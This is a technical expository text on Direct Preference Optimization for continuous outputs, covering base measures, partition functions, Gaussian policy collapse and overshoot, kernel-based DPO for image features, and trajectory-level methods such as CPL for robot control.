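For policy gradients, Fujita and Maeda proved that using the probability beyond the limit leaves the expected gradient unchanged and never increases its variance. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) extends the result to a larger class of base measures. Both proofs average over actions drawn from the current policy, but DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the proofs do not show that the two approaches give the same DPO update.

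### Binned models against continuous ones

A developer might want to train a policy that outputs binned actions against a reference that outputs continuous ones. If each token stands for the centre of its bin, the set of bin centres has probability one under the policy and zero under the reference. The two distributions are therefore mutually singular, so neither has a Radon–Nikodym derivative with respect to the other, and the log-ratio does not exist.

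There are two ways to put both models on the same base measure. One is to integrate the reference's density over each bin, so that both models give probabilities. The other is to have the policy draw a uniform random point within the chosen bin, so that both models have densities. The policy's density is then the bin's probability divided by the bin's width.

Dividing the policy's bin probability directly by the reference's density is wrong. For a narrow bin of width h, the probability is approximately the density times h, so this error adds log h to the log-ratio. If all bins have the same width, the winner and the loser get the same extra term, which cancels in the margin. If the winner's bin is 0.05 wide and the loser's is 0.01 wide, the error adds β · log 5, or 1.61β, to the margin. Bins have unequal widths, for example, when developers choose the edges so that each bin holds the same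 number of training examples.

Once the bins are fixed, their probabilities do not depend on the coordinates. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that this approach depends on how the developer partitions the space.

### Rotations and outputs of varying dimension

Equal coordinate steps do not always cover equal volumes. *Statistical Disaggregation* (2025) gives the example of changing from Cartesian to polar coordinates, where dx dy = r dr dθ. The same small steps in radius and angle cover ten times as much area at r = 10 as at r = 1. A uniform distribution over r and θ is therefore not uniform over the plane.

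The orientation of a robot's gripper or of a molecule raises the same issue. Three angles (yaw, pitch and roll) describe a rotation. The natural volume of a small set of rotations is proportional to cos(pitch) times the product of the three angle steps. One can define a density with respect to either the angles or this volume. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that a density defined with respect to such a geometric volume transforms like an ordinary function when the coordinates change, with no Jacobian factor.

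DPO can use either density if both models use the same one. If a program computes the policy's density with respect to the angles and the reference's with respect to the natural volume, it adds log cos(pitch) to each log-ratio, apart from a constant that cancels. For a winner at a pitch of 80° and a loser at 0°, the resulting error in the margin works out to −1.75β.

Angles also wrap around, so 190° and −170° are the same direction. A model that draws an angle from a Gaussian can produce that direction as either number, so its density there is the sum of the Gaussian densities at 190°, −170° and every other equivalent angle. A similar sum applies to quaternions, which represent a rotation by four numbers, because a quaternion and its negative give the same rotation.

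Other generators produce outputs of different sizes. For example, a molecule generator may place 20 atoms in one molecule and 22 in another, which gives 60 coordinates for the first and 66 for the second. A 60-dimensional volume cannot measure the second molecule, but a base measure can use a separate volume for each size. The density is then the probability of the number of atoms n times the density of their positions given n, and the log-ratio splits into two parts:

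log[π_θ(n|x)/π_ref(n|x)] + log[p_θ(y|x, n)/p_ref(y|x, n)].

Each part compares the two models on an output of one size, so the units cancel and the winner and loser can have different numbers of atoms. The first part is zero if both models draw n from the same fixed distribution, but omitting it is an error if training can change how often the policy produces each size.

### Deterministic generators

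A network that returns a single output f_θ(x) for each context puts all its probability on one point. Once training moves that point away from the reference model's output f_ref(x), the two models are mutually singular. Even at the start, when the points coincide, at most one output of a preference pair can have positive probability.

Random input does not always give a generator a density over its outputs. If a generator turns 100 random numbers into an image with a million pixel values, its possible images usually lie on a surface with zero volume in the space of all images, as *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) explains. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) argues that real images lie close to such a surface but not exactly on one, so the generator's set of possible images has probability zero under the real distribution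 and the KL divergence is infinite.

The same problem affects DPO when the policy and the reference are both such generators. Training usually moves the policy's surface, and the two surfaces may then share no images, or only a set that both models produce with probability zero. In either case the log-ratio is undefined, even though both models can still generate images. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that, for a bounded reward, the objective J equals minus infinity whenever the KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

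Adding noise to the output makes the distributions overlap. For a deterministic network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the log-ratio has a simple derivation. The normalising constants cancel, which leaves

log-ratio = [‖y − f_ref(x)‖² − ‖y − f_θ(x)‖²] / (2σ²).

An output has a positive implicit reward if it is closer to the policy's prediction than to the reference's. The developer has to choose the noise scale σ because it was not part of the original network, and halving it multiplies every margin by four. The noisy generator is also a different model from the one that will run if the noise is later switched off.

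### Training an unnormalised score

Some continuous generators assign a score s_θ(x, y) to each output without computing the density itself. The density they define is

p_θ(y|x) = exp(s_θ(x, y)) / N_θ(x), with N_θ(x) = ∫ exp(s_θ(x, y)) dμ(y).

The normaliser N_θ(x) is usually impractical to compute, but DPO can train s_θ without it because it cancels in the margin, as the softmax denominator does for a catalogue of items.

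The loss also stays finite when N_θ is infinite, in which case the score defines no generator. Suppose judges prefer larger values of y, and the score on the whole real line is s_θ(y) = θy. Raising θ fits the labels well, but exp(θy) has an infinite integral for every θ, so there is no distribution to sample from. The same score does define a distribution on a bounded interval such as [−1, 1].

Hejna and colleagues encountered this constraint when deriving their method for continuous actions. They could have learned an advantage function A(x, y), which measures how much worse an action is than the optimal policy's choice, but exp(A/α) would have to integrate to one, and enforcing that is intractable for large networks in continuous spaces. They instead train a policy whose density already integrates to one.

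Another way to keep the score normalisable is to write s_θ = log p_ref + g_θ/β, where p_ref is the reference density and the network's output g_θ never exceeds a fixed number G. Then N_θ = ∫ p_ref · exp(g_θ/β) dμ ≤ exp(G/β), which is finite. The implicit reward of this model is g_θ, up to a term that depends only on the context. Generating outputs still requires an algorithm that can sample from an unnormalised density.

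### When the optimal policy exists

The true reward must also give a finite partition function Z(x), which is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the reference model's outputs. The optimal policy divides by Z(x). With a finite set of outputs and finite rewards, Z(x) is always finite, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes. With continuous outputs, rare outputs with very large rewards can make it infinite. Dymetman therefore includes the finiteness of Z as a condition for the optimum, and points out that it always holds if the reward has an upper bound.

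The first example to derive has a Gaussian reference with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and a reward of c·y² with c positive. The integrand of Z is proportional to

exp(−y²/(2σ²)) · exp(c·y²/β) = exp(−[1/(2σ²) − c/β] · y²).

The integral is finite only if the bracket is positive, which means c/β < 1/(2σ²). The optimal policy is then a Gaussian with variance σ²/(1 − 2cσ²/β). With σ = 1 and c = 1, β must be greater than 2. The optimal variance is 2 at β = 4, 5 at β = 2.5 and 21 at β = 2.1. At β = 2, the bracket is zero and no optimal policy exists.

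At β = 2, a Gaussian policy with variance s² has an average reward of s² and a KL divergence of (s² − 1 − log s²)/2, so the objective is J = 1 + log s², which grows without limit as the policy widens. By contrast, a reward of c·y always gives a finite Z with this reference, and the optimal policy is the reference Gaussian with its mean shifted by cσ²/β.

When the reference has heavier tails, Z can be infinite even with a linear reward. The Laplace distribution of scale b has density exp(−|y|/b)/(2b). If the reward is c·y with c > 0, the integrand of Z for large positive y is proportional to exp(−(1/b − c/β) · y). The derivation therefore requires c/β < 1/b, in which case Z = 1/(1 − (bc/β)²). With b = c = 1, Z is 1.33 at β = 2 but infinite at β = 1.

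In both examples, a larger β makes Z finite. But a Gaussian reference with a reward of y⁴ gives an infinite Z for every β, because y⁴/β eventually exceeds y²/(2σ²). This reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning that the probability of it exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average under the reference, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

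Such policies are easy to construct for the reward y⁴ and σ = 1. A policy that follows the reference, except that it lands beyond 10 in either direction once in 1,000 outputs, gains about 10 in average reward at a KL divergence of 0.045. If it instead lands beyond 100 once in a million outputs, it gains about 100 at a KL divergence of 0.005. The KL penalty therefore barely restrains rare, extreme outputs of this kind.

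Kwa and colleagues checked whether reward models for text have such tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two reward models, and 16,000 sequences from a chatbot with one of them. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This does not show that rewards for continuous outputs have light tails, because those rewards often come from formulas. For example, a reward of 1/|y − y*| for closeness to a target y* grows without limit near the target. If the reference density is positive there, Z is infinite for every β, even when the outputs are confined to a short interval. Capping the reward makes Z finite.

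The DPO loss contains no Z, so an infinite Z does not show up directly in the training curve. The implicit reward β · log(p_θ/p_ref) of a normalised policy always has a partition function of at most 1, because ∫ p_ref · (p_θ/p_ref) dμ cannot exceed the policy's total probability. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem that implicit rewards lose no generality therefore needs a finite Z when outputs are continuous. If the true reward has an infinite Z, no normalised policy can reproduce all its preferences, however much data the developer collects.

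### Losses without a reference model

Reference-free losses, such as Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) for language models, use log π_θ(y|x) alone. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of SimPO by replacing the KL penalty in J with an entropy bonus, which rewards a more spread-out policy. If the bonus has weight α, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/α). The partition function cancels as before, leaving the DPO loss without its reference terms and with α in place of β. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the length of the output and requires the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a fixed amount.

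With a finite set of outputs, maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so this loss is DPO with a uniform reference model. For continuous outputs, log π_θ is a log-density, and *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization* shows that the corresponding entropy is the negative of the KL divergence from Lebesgue measure. The base measure therefore acts as the reference model. A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is generally not uniform in another, so the result of training depends on the choice of coordinates.

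Suppose, for example, that judges split evenly between the squashed actions 0.964 and 0, which come from u = 2 and u = 0. The loss is then smallest when the two outputs have equal density. If one program scores actions after squashing, the policy's density over actions becomes equal at 0.964 and 0. If another scores them before squashing, the density over u becomes equal at 2 and 0, which makes the density over actions about 14 times higher at 0.964 than at 0. Two correct programs therefore produce different policies from the same labels.

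The choice of coordinates can change the margin almost without restriction. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any strictly positive density on a convex region, one can choose coordinates that give the density any continuous values bounded below by a positive constant. A change of coordinates can therefore reverse the density ranking of two outputs without changing the distribution. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) notes that the value with the highest density generally changes when the variable is transformed, whereas likelihood ratios do not.

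A change of units does not affect the margin if the winner and the loser have the same number of coordinates. Converting d coordinates from metres to millimetres subtracts d · log 1000 from both log-densities, so the subtractions cancel. If the winner is a molecule with one more atom than the loser, it has three more coordinates, and the conversion lowers the margin by 3α · log 1000, or 20.7α. Dividing each log-density by its number of coordinates, as SimPO does with text length, makes the subtraction log 1000 for both outputs, so it cancels. This division does not remove the effect of a nonlinear change such as tanh.

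Without a reference distribution, a bounded reward no longer guarantees an optimal policy. If the reward is zero everywhere on the real line, the partition function is the integral of 1 over that line, which is infinite. Entropy then increases without limit as the policy widens, so no policy is optimal. A reward of −c·y² falls quickly enough away from zero for an optimal policy to exist, and that policy is a Gaussian with variance α/(2c). A bounded reward is sufficient if the outputs lie in a bounded range, as joint angles with mechanical limits do.

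## What the loss does to a Gaussian output distribution

A Gaussian is the simplest continuous output distribution, and robot policies often use one with a fixed variance. When the output is a single number, we can work out by hand where training on the DPO loss moves the mean and the spread.

### Squared errors and a linear margin

Let the policy and the reference be Gaussians with means μ_θ and μ_ref and the same fixed standard deviation σ. (Followed by a bracket, σ still stands for the logistic function.) The normalising constants cancel, as they did for the deterministic network with added noise, and the margin is

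m = β/(2σ²) · {[(y_w − μ_ref)² − (y_w − μ_θ)²] − [(y_l − μ_ref)² − (y_l − μ_θ)²]}.

The loss therefore depends on a difference of squared errors, a form that returns in the losses for denoising models. It falls when the policy's mean moves closer to the winner, or further from the loser. Multiplying out the squares leaves

m = β(y_w − y_l)(μ_θ − μ_ref)/σ².

The margin is linear in the policy's mean. When outputs have several coordinates, the product of differences becomes a dot product, so moving the mean perpendicular to the line between the two outputs does not change the loss for that pair.

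### How far the mean moves

Suppose a policy outputs a gripper position from a Gaussian with σ = 0.1 and μ_ref = 0.4, and judges compare a preferred position y_w = 0.5 with a rejected position y_l = 0.3. With β = 0.1, the margin is 2(μ_θ − 0.4). If the mean moves to 0.5, the margin is 0.2, which corresponds to 55% of judges preferring y_w. If 80% of them prefer it, the mean has to move past 0.5 to match that rate.

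As with discrete outputs, the loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the observed preference rate, which for 80% is log 4 ≈ 1.386. The fitted mean is therefore about 1.09, almost six standard deviations beyond the winner, and the winner's density is 26 million times lower than under the reference. The loss is still at its minimum because the loser's density has fallen by a further factor of a million. Labelling errors also move the mean, because the margin matches the log-odds of the recorded labels instead of the true preferences, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows. If one label in ten flips at random, the observed rate drops to 74% and the fitted mean to 0.92.

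In general, for a preference rate p,

μ_θ − μ_ref = σ² · log[p/(1 − p)] / [β(y_w − y_l)].

The shift is larger when the two outputs are closer together. If 80% of judges preferred 0.41 to 0.39, the mean would move by 6.9, because the same preference over a tenth of the distance implies a reward ten times as steep. A larger β reduces the shift. In the original example, the mean stays at or below the winner if β is at least 0.69.

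If the labels never conflict, the log-odds are infinite and no finite mean minimises the loss. The loss is 0.018 with the mean at 2.4, and it keeps falling as the mean increases. Leaving out the reference model does not prevent this, because the midpoint between the two outputs then replaces μ_ref in the formula. In this example both are 0.4, so the result is identical.

### Rewards that the family can express

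When the policy and the reference model are Gaussians with the same fixed variance σ², the implicit reward of an output y is β(μ_θ − μ_ref)y/σ² plus a constant, which is linear in y. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem that implicit rewards lose no generality assumes an unrestricted policy, so it does not hold for these Gaussians.

If the true reward is linear, a mean of 1.09 is correct. The judges in the example would then prefer 0.7 to 0.5, and 0.9 to 0.7. But a gripper usually has a best position, with worse ones on either side.

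For example, suppose the reward is −10(y − 0.5)², which peaks at 0.5, with σ and β kept at 0.1 and μ_ref at 0.4. Among Gaussians of this variance, the objective J is highest at a mean of 0.467. DPO instead moves the mean to about 0.6 if the pairs come from the reference model. Most of those outputs lie around 0.4, where the reward rises with an average slope of about 2. The fitted line has roughly that slope everywhere, including beyond the peak, so the mean moves by 2σ²/β = 0.2. The average reward at 0.6 is almost the same as at 0.4, so the policy incurs a KL penalty for almost no gain in reward. Reinforcement learning with the same Gaussians would settle at 0.467, because it scores new outputs as the mean moves.

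More rounds do not necessarily help. If the developer uses the new policy as the reference and collects new pairs from it, the slope around 0.6 is about −2, and the next round moves the mean back to about 0.4.

### When training also sets the variance

Now let the policy have its own standard deviation s, while the reference keeps σ. The log-ratio becomes

log(σ/s) + (y − μ_ref)²/(2σ²) − (y − μ_θ)²/(2s²).

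The y² terms no longer cancel, so the implicit reward is quadratic, with a coefficient of (β/2)(1/σ² − 1/s²) on y². This coefficient can take any value below β/(2σ²). With a Gaussian reference, the partition function is finite only below the same limit, so the family can express every quadratic reward that has an optimal policy. It still cannot express a reward with two peaks, such as one that favours passing an obstacle on either side.

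For the peaked reward, the unrestricted optimum of J is a Gaussian with mean 0.467 and standard deviation 0.058, so the objective itself causes some narrowing. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* derives this kind of solution for a reward equal to minus the squared distance from a target. It also proves that if each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, the mean converges to the target and the variance shrinks towards zero, provided the pairs cover all possible outputs. In the example, ten such rounds would give a mean of 0.495 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

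With a single pair, however, the loss rewards narrowing the distribution even though the judgements do not support it. The term log(σ/s) is the same for the winner and the loser, so it cancels in the margin. In the gripper example, with the mean at the winner, the margin is 0.002/s², which grows as s shrinks.

| Standard deviation s | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
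| 0.02 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.000000002 |

As s shrinks with the mean at the winner, the loss goes to zero and the policy produces almost nothing except the winner. The judges said only that 0.5 was better than 0.3, so the developer doesn't know how they would rate 0.48 or 0.55. In this example the loss also goes to zero for any other fixed mean above 0.4, because the loser's density then falls faster than the winner's.

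Learning the variance also does not prevent overshoot. An 80% preference rate fixes only one relation between the mean and s, which a mean of 0.5 with s = 0.038 would satisfy. But when training starts from the reference, the gradient for s is zero, so only the mean moves at first. If training takes small steps on the mean and log s at the same rate, it ends at a mean of 0.86 with s = 0.081. If the labels never conflict, the mean keeps moving away while s shrinks, and s has fallen to 0.037 by the time the mean reaches 1.4.

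A small variance can also make training unstable. For a fixed pair, the derivative of the margin with respect to the mean is β(y_w − y_l)/s², which rises from 2 to 200 as s falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, prove that the gradient of such a loss has no upper bound as the variance shrinks. The gradient grows more slowly when the pairs come from the current policy, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* bounds it by a multiple of β/s. This is because two samples from a narrow policy are typically only about s apart, while the distance between recorded samples does not shrink with s.

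### Variance floors, likelihood terms and losses on the mean

The simplest remedy for collapse is a lower limit on s, which also limits the gradient. When Hejna and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning baseline with PPO, they found it crucial to keep the policy's standard deviation at 0.5 or above. PPO uses a different loss, but the algebra also applies to DPO. A lower limit does not prevent overshoot, because the margin remains linear in the mean once s reaches the limit.

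Adding a likelihood term, −w · log π_θ(y_w|x) with weight w, to the loss has nearly the opposite effect, because it pulls the mean towards the winner. In the example, with fixed variance and labels that never conflict, a weight of 0.1 gives the mean a finite optimum at 0.58 instead of leaving it to diverge. But if s is free and there is only one winner, the likelihood grows without limit as s shrinks around that winner, so the term encourages collapse. It prevents collapse only when the same context has several different winners. With winners at 0.45 and 0.55, for instance, the likelihood is highest at s = 0.05 and falls steeply below that.

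The term can even widen the policy. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses policies that learn by maximum likelihood from the best action found by a search. If that action is more than one standard deviation from the mean, it increases the variance, and the wider policy has a lower return even if its mean is right.

Hejna and colleagues' factor λ, which scales down the loser's log-probability in their reference-free loss, gives a finite optimum too. At fixed variance, the loss is lowest where −(y_w − μ_θ)² + λ(y_l − μ_θ)² is highest, which is at

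μ_θ = y_w + λ(y_w − y_l)/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.5, a value used in the paper, the mean stops at 0.7, which is still past the winner by exactly the distance between the two outputs.

Liu and colleagues avoid the variance altogether. In their system a person takes over when a robot goes wrong, and the person's action becomes the winner against the action the policy would have taken. The loss acts only on the policy's mean action a, after squashing:

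(a − y_w)² + 1/[(a − y_l)² + ε].

The small constant ε keeps the second term finite, and the gradient has a limit that does not depend on s. In a block-insertion task on a real robot, the full system succeeded 90% of the time after 30 minutes of training, against 80% without this loss. Liu and colleagues did not test a version with log-probabilities, so the result does not show that the variance would have caused problems. Their loss can also push the mean past the winner. For the pair 0.5 and 0.3 with a very small ε, the loss is about 25 when the mean is at the winner and 2.3 when the mean is at the action limit of 1. Their system also guides the policy with a learned estimate of each action's value, which can counteract this overshoot.

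### Bounded, mixed and binned outputs

A different family of distributions can change both problems. A Beta distribution covers only the interval from 0 to 1, so its mean cannot leave that range. Its log-density is a weighted sum of log y and log(1 − y), plus a constant, but training can still raise one weight until nearly all outputs lie at the edge. *Beyond Distributions* (Lin, 2025), a reinforcement learning paper, notes that Beta distributions scale poorly to many dimensions and lack an efficient way to pass gradients through a sampled action. The second drawback does not matter for DPO, which only scores recorded outputs.

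Mixtures of Gaussians can express rewards with several peaks. They can also greatly reduce how much collapse raises the margin. Suppose half of the policy's probability stays on the reference Gaussian and the other half follows a Gaussian centred on the winner. When the second component narrows to s = 0.01, the margin is 0.29, compared with 20 for a single Gaussian. The broad component keeps the loser's density at half its reference value or more, so the margin can grow only through the winner's density. This protection lasts only while the broad component keeps its weight and position, and training may change both. Lin warns that mixtures risk mode collapse, in which the policy loses some of its peaks.

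With binned outputs, each bin can have its own score, so the policy can express any reward over the bins. A comparison between two bins then gives no reason to favour a third one further along. But an ordinary softmax ignores the order of the bins, so a preference for one bin need not carry over to its neighbours. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space with Unimodal Probability Distributions for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes the order into account by giving the bins Poisson probabilities, which rise to a single peak and fall away on both sides. This policy learned faster than the alternatives on simulated robots, but it was trained with reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

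Under DPO, the Poisson version would have the same limitation as the fixed-variance Gaussian, because its implicit reward is also a straight line, this time in the bin number. The Poisson probability of bin k is λ^k · e^(−λ)/k!, where λ is now the Poisson parameter, so the log-ratio is k · log(λ/λ_ref) plus a constant.

### A DPO loss for continuous image features

*SILMM* (Qu, Li et al., 2024) applied a Gaussian version of DPO to the image generator DreamLLM. DreamLLM's language model turns a prompt into a sequence of 64 continuous feature vectors, which a separate decoder turns into an image. The language model always produces the same features for a given prompt, so it provides neither varied outputs to compare nor a probability density.

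The model generated 30 images for each of 16,000 prompts, with dropout switched on to vary the outputs by disabling random parts of the network. It scored its own images by answering yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether an object was present. Pairing each of the ten best images with each of the ten worst gave 100 preference pairs per prompt.

For the density, Qu and colleagues first considered running the network several times with dropout and fitting a Gaussian to the resulting features. They rejected this as too expensive to repeat throughout training. Instead, they took the network's ordinary output as the mean and assumed one fixed variance for all coordinates. This gives the squared-error loss derived above, with a constant γ = β/(2σ²) in front. They then replaced the squared distance with a general distance function k, and called the result kernel-based continuous DPO:

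m = γ · [k(H_ref, H_w) − k(H, H_w) − k(H_ref, H_l) + k(H, H_l)].

H and H_ref are the features from the policy and the reference, and H_w and H_l are those of the winner and the loser. The distance function made a large difference on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that uses other models to check whether images match their prompts:

| Training of DreamLLM | Attributes (colour, shape, texture) | Layout | Complex prompts |
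|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.94 | 23.74 | 23.01 |
| Squared-error fine-tuning on winners | 12.25 | 0.75 | 11.71 |
| DPO, Euclidean distance | 23.65 | 24.34 | 23.08 |
| DPO, Euclidean distance, averaged features | 26.75 | 24.70 | 25.12 |
| DPO, cosine distance, maximum of features | 29.18 | 25.01 | 12.27 |
| DPO, cosine distance, averaged features | 34.85 | 25.51 | 25.31 |

The loss that follows directly from the Gaussian assumption barely improved the model. Most of the gain came from averaging the 64 vectors into one and comparing directions instead of positions. Fine-tuning on the winners with the same squared error, which amounts to maximising a fixed-variance Gaussian likelihood, severely damaged the model. Adding a likelihood term is therefore not necessarily safe for features like these.

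The cosine distance, which Qu and colleagues present as a generalisation, also corresponds to a proper density, the von Mises–Fisher distribution. This is a bell-shaped distribution over directions, and its log-density is a concentration κ times the cosine of the angle to the mean direction, plus a constant. If the policy and the reference share the same κ, their DPO margin is exactly the cosine version of the formula, with γ = βκ. Lin describes the distribution as hard to compute with because its normaliser involves Bessel functions and sampling from it is slow. Neither problem arises here, since the normaliser cancels and dropout supplies the samples.

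Directions are bounded, so the loss has a finite optimum even when labels never conflict, but that optimum can be far from the winner. For example, if the winner and the loser are 20° apart, the loss for this pair alone is lowest at 80° from the winner, on the side away from the loser.

Qu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure over three rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. The trained DreamLLM scored 39.94 on attributes, and its score on a second benchmark with long, detailed prompts rose from 53.93 to 64.22. They also trained SEED-LLaMA, which represents images as discrete tokens, with the ordinary DPO loss. Its attribute score rose from 19.20 to 39.60, and its score on the second benchmark rose from 47.12 to 57.31. They suggest that the discrete model gained more overall because it started out weaker and because discrete DPO is more stable than a continuous version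 that relies on several simplifications.

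## Policies that choose actions

A policy in a control problem takes a state s as its context, such as a set of joint angles or a camera image with a written instruction, and outputs an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and the policy acts again. People usually judge the behaviour that results from many such steps, so the training method has to divide one judgement among many actions.

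### One action in one state

DPO applies unchanged when a preference pair consists of two actions in the same state, such as two of three possible grasps. The partition function is then Z(s), which is the same for both actions.

The reward needs more care than it does for a chatbot, because an action affects which states come later. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward that follows action a in state s if the policy acts optimally afterwards, minus the KL penalties on those later steps. If judges compare actions by this value, the DPO optimum π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q*(s, a)/β)/Z(s) is also the optimal policy for the whole task. If the judges look only at the immediate result, the policy becomes short-sighted. For example, they might prefer a quick grasp that leaves a mug upside down, although the robot then has to turn it over before filling it.

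Recorded data rarely contain two actions from exactly the same continuous state, so many methods compare longer stretches of behaviour instead.

### From actions to trajectories

A trajectory ζ is a sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T. Its probability, given the starting state, combines the policy's choices with the environment's transition probabilities P:

p(ζ|s₁) = π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · P(s₃|s₂, a₂) · … · π(a_T|s_T).

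The transition probabilities are usually unknown, but they are the same for the policy and the reference, so they cancel in the log-ratio:

log[p_θ(ζ|s₁)/p_ref(ζ|s₁)] = Σ_t [log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − log π_ref(a_t|s_t)].

Replacing the single log-ratio with this sum gives a DPO loss for trajectories. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss to train robot policies, under the name trajectory-wise preference optimisation.

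All the actions in a pair share the weight σ(−m), so the loss favours raising the probability of every action in the winning trajectory, including its mistakes. The log-ratio can also become large because it is summed over every token in the trajectory. If a trajectory has 100 actions of seven tokens each, and training makes every token 1% more probable, the log-ratio is about 7.

Although the dynamics cancel, the partition function remains and now depends on the starting state. Suppose a block starts next to its bin in one attempt and across the table in another, and β · log Z is 3 for the easy start and 1 for the hard one. If the robot does exactly as well as its policy should from each start, the rewards are also 3 and 1, and judges who compare the attempts prefer the easy one 88% of the time. Minimising the DPO loss then makes the actions in the easy attempt more probable, even though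 the correct log-ratios are zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by pairing trajectories that start from the same state.

Random dynamics cause a different problem, even when trajectories start from the same state. The derivation of DPO reweights whole outputs by exp(r/β). For a trajectory, this reweights the environment's random events as well as the actions, but a policy controls only the actions.

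Suppose a robot can place a part carefully, which always earns a reward of 1, or toss it, which earns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses each action half the time, and β is 1. In the reweighted distribution, 99.9% of the actions are tosses, and nearly all of those tosses succeed. No policy can produce this distribution, because only one toss in five succeeds.

The best achievable policy depends on the average rewards, which are 2 for tossing and 1 for placing, and it tosses 73% of the time. Trajectory DPO does not find this policy either. Judges who compare outcomes according to Bradley–Terry prefer a toss to a placement in 0.2 · σ(9) + 0.8 · σ(−1) = 41.5% of comparisons. Both outcomes of a toss have the same log-ratio, so the policy that minimises the loss tosses 41.5% of the time. Training therefore makes the better action less likely, even though every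 label follows the assumed model.

### Preferences based on regret

Hejna and colleagues published Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) in October 2023, about five months after DPO. Following earlier work by Bradley Knox and others, they changed the assumption about what people compare from the reward collected along the way to regret, which measures how much worse the actions were than optimal ones.

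The motivating example is a task that gives a reward only at a goal. Two short segments that don't reach the goal both have a total reward of zero, even if one moves towards it and the other moves away. A person would presumably prefer the first, which has lower regret.

The advantage of an action is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where V*(s) is the value of the state under the optimal policy. The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, with later steps discounted by powers of a factor γ. The preference model is then

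P(ζ_w beats ζ_l) = σ(Σ_w γ^t · A*(s_t, a_t) − Σ_l γ^t · A*(s_t, a_t)).

The next step expresses the advantage through the policy. With a KL penalty of weight α at each step, the optimal policy in a state is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q*(s, a)/α)/Z(s), with V*(s) = α · log Z(s).

The logarithm of the partition function is therefore the value of the state, up to the factor α. Since the advantage already subtracts this value,

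A*(s, a) = α · log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)],

with no partition function left over. Substituting the trainable policy gives the reference-based version of CPL:

L = −E[log σ(α · Σ_w γ^t · log[π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] − α · Σ_l γ^t · log[π_θ(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)])].

With γ = 1 and α = β, this is the trajectory DPO loss. Unlike the trajectory derivation, the regret model allows comparisons between segments that start in different states, because no terms have to cancel between them. A judge who responds to regret also favours the toss over the placement with probability σ(2 − 1) = 73%, whether or not the toss succeeds, so the optimal policy minimises the loss. This requires people to judge a decision separately from how it happened to turn out.

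When the dynamics are deterministic and γ = 1, each advantage equals r(s_t, a_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t). Summing the advantages over a segment cancels the intermediate values, leaving the total reward plus the final state's value minus the starting state's value. For complete episodes from the same start, judges who compare total rewards therefore give the same preferences as judges who compare regrets. Their preferences can differ when segments stop partway, because one segment may end in a much better state than the other.

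DPO is the one-step case of CPL. If the task ends after one action, Q*(s, a) is the reward r(s, a), and if both actions come from the same state, V*(s) cancels.

The main version of CPL, like SimPO, replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so the advantage is A*(s, a) = α · log π*(a|s) and the loss has no reference terms. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model. With finite data, they break ties between equally good solutions using the factor λ, which here multiplies the loser's whole sum of log-probabilities.

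Suppose two comparisons have the same ordinary loss, but each segment in the second has a total log-probability δ lower than its counterpart in the first. With λ, the second comparison's margin is α(1 − λ)δ lower than the first's, so its loss is higher.

### How CPL performed in simulation

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, which simulates robot-arm problems such as opening a drawer or picking a part from a bin. For each task, they trained a mediocre policy, recorded 2,500 episodes of it acting with added noise, and cut 64-step segments from the recordings. The success rates of these recordings ranged from 16% to 60%.

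The preference labels came from regret estimates by an expert policy trained to succeed every time. One dataset had 2,500 segments with labels for every possible pair, or about 3.1 million comparisons. The other had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, with each segment appearing in one comparison.

The policies were Gaussians with a fixed variance, and the program used −‖μ_θ(s) − a‖² as the log-probability, without the normalising constant. The researchers set α to 0.1, λ to 0.5 and γ to 1. Because λ is below 1, the constant would not cancel, so leaving it out shifts every margin by a fixed amount.

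The main comparison was with P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then trains a policy on the recorded data with an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the policies received the simulator's state directly, CPL outperformed the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with the sparse comparisons, and did better still with the dense ones. With 64 × 64 images as input, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on a fifth when the comparisons were dense, and the two methods were about equal on most tasks when they were sparse.

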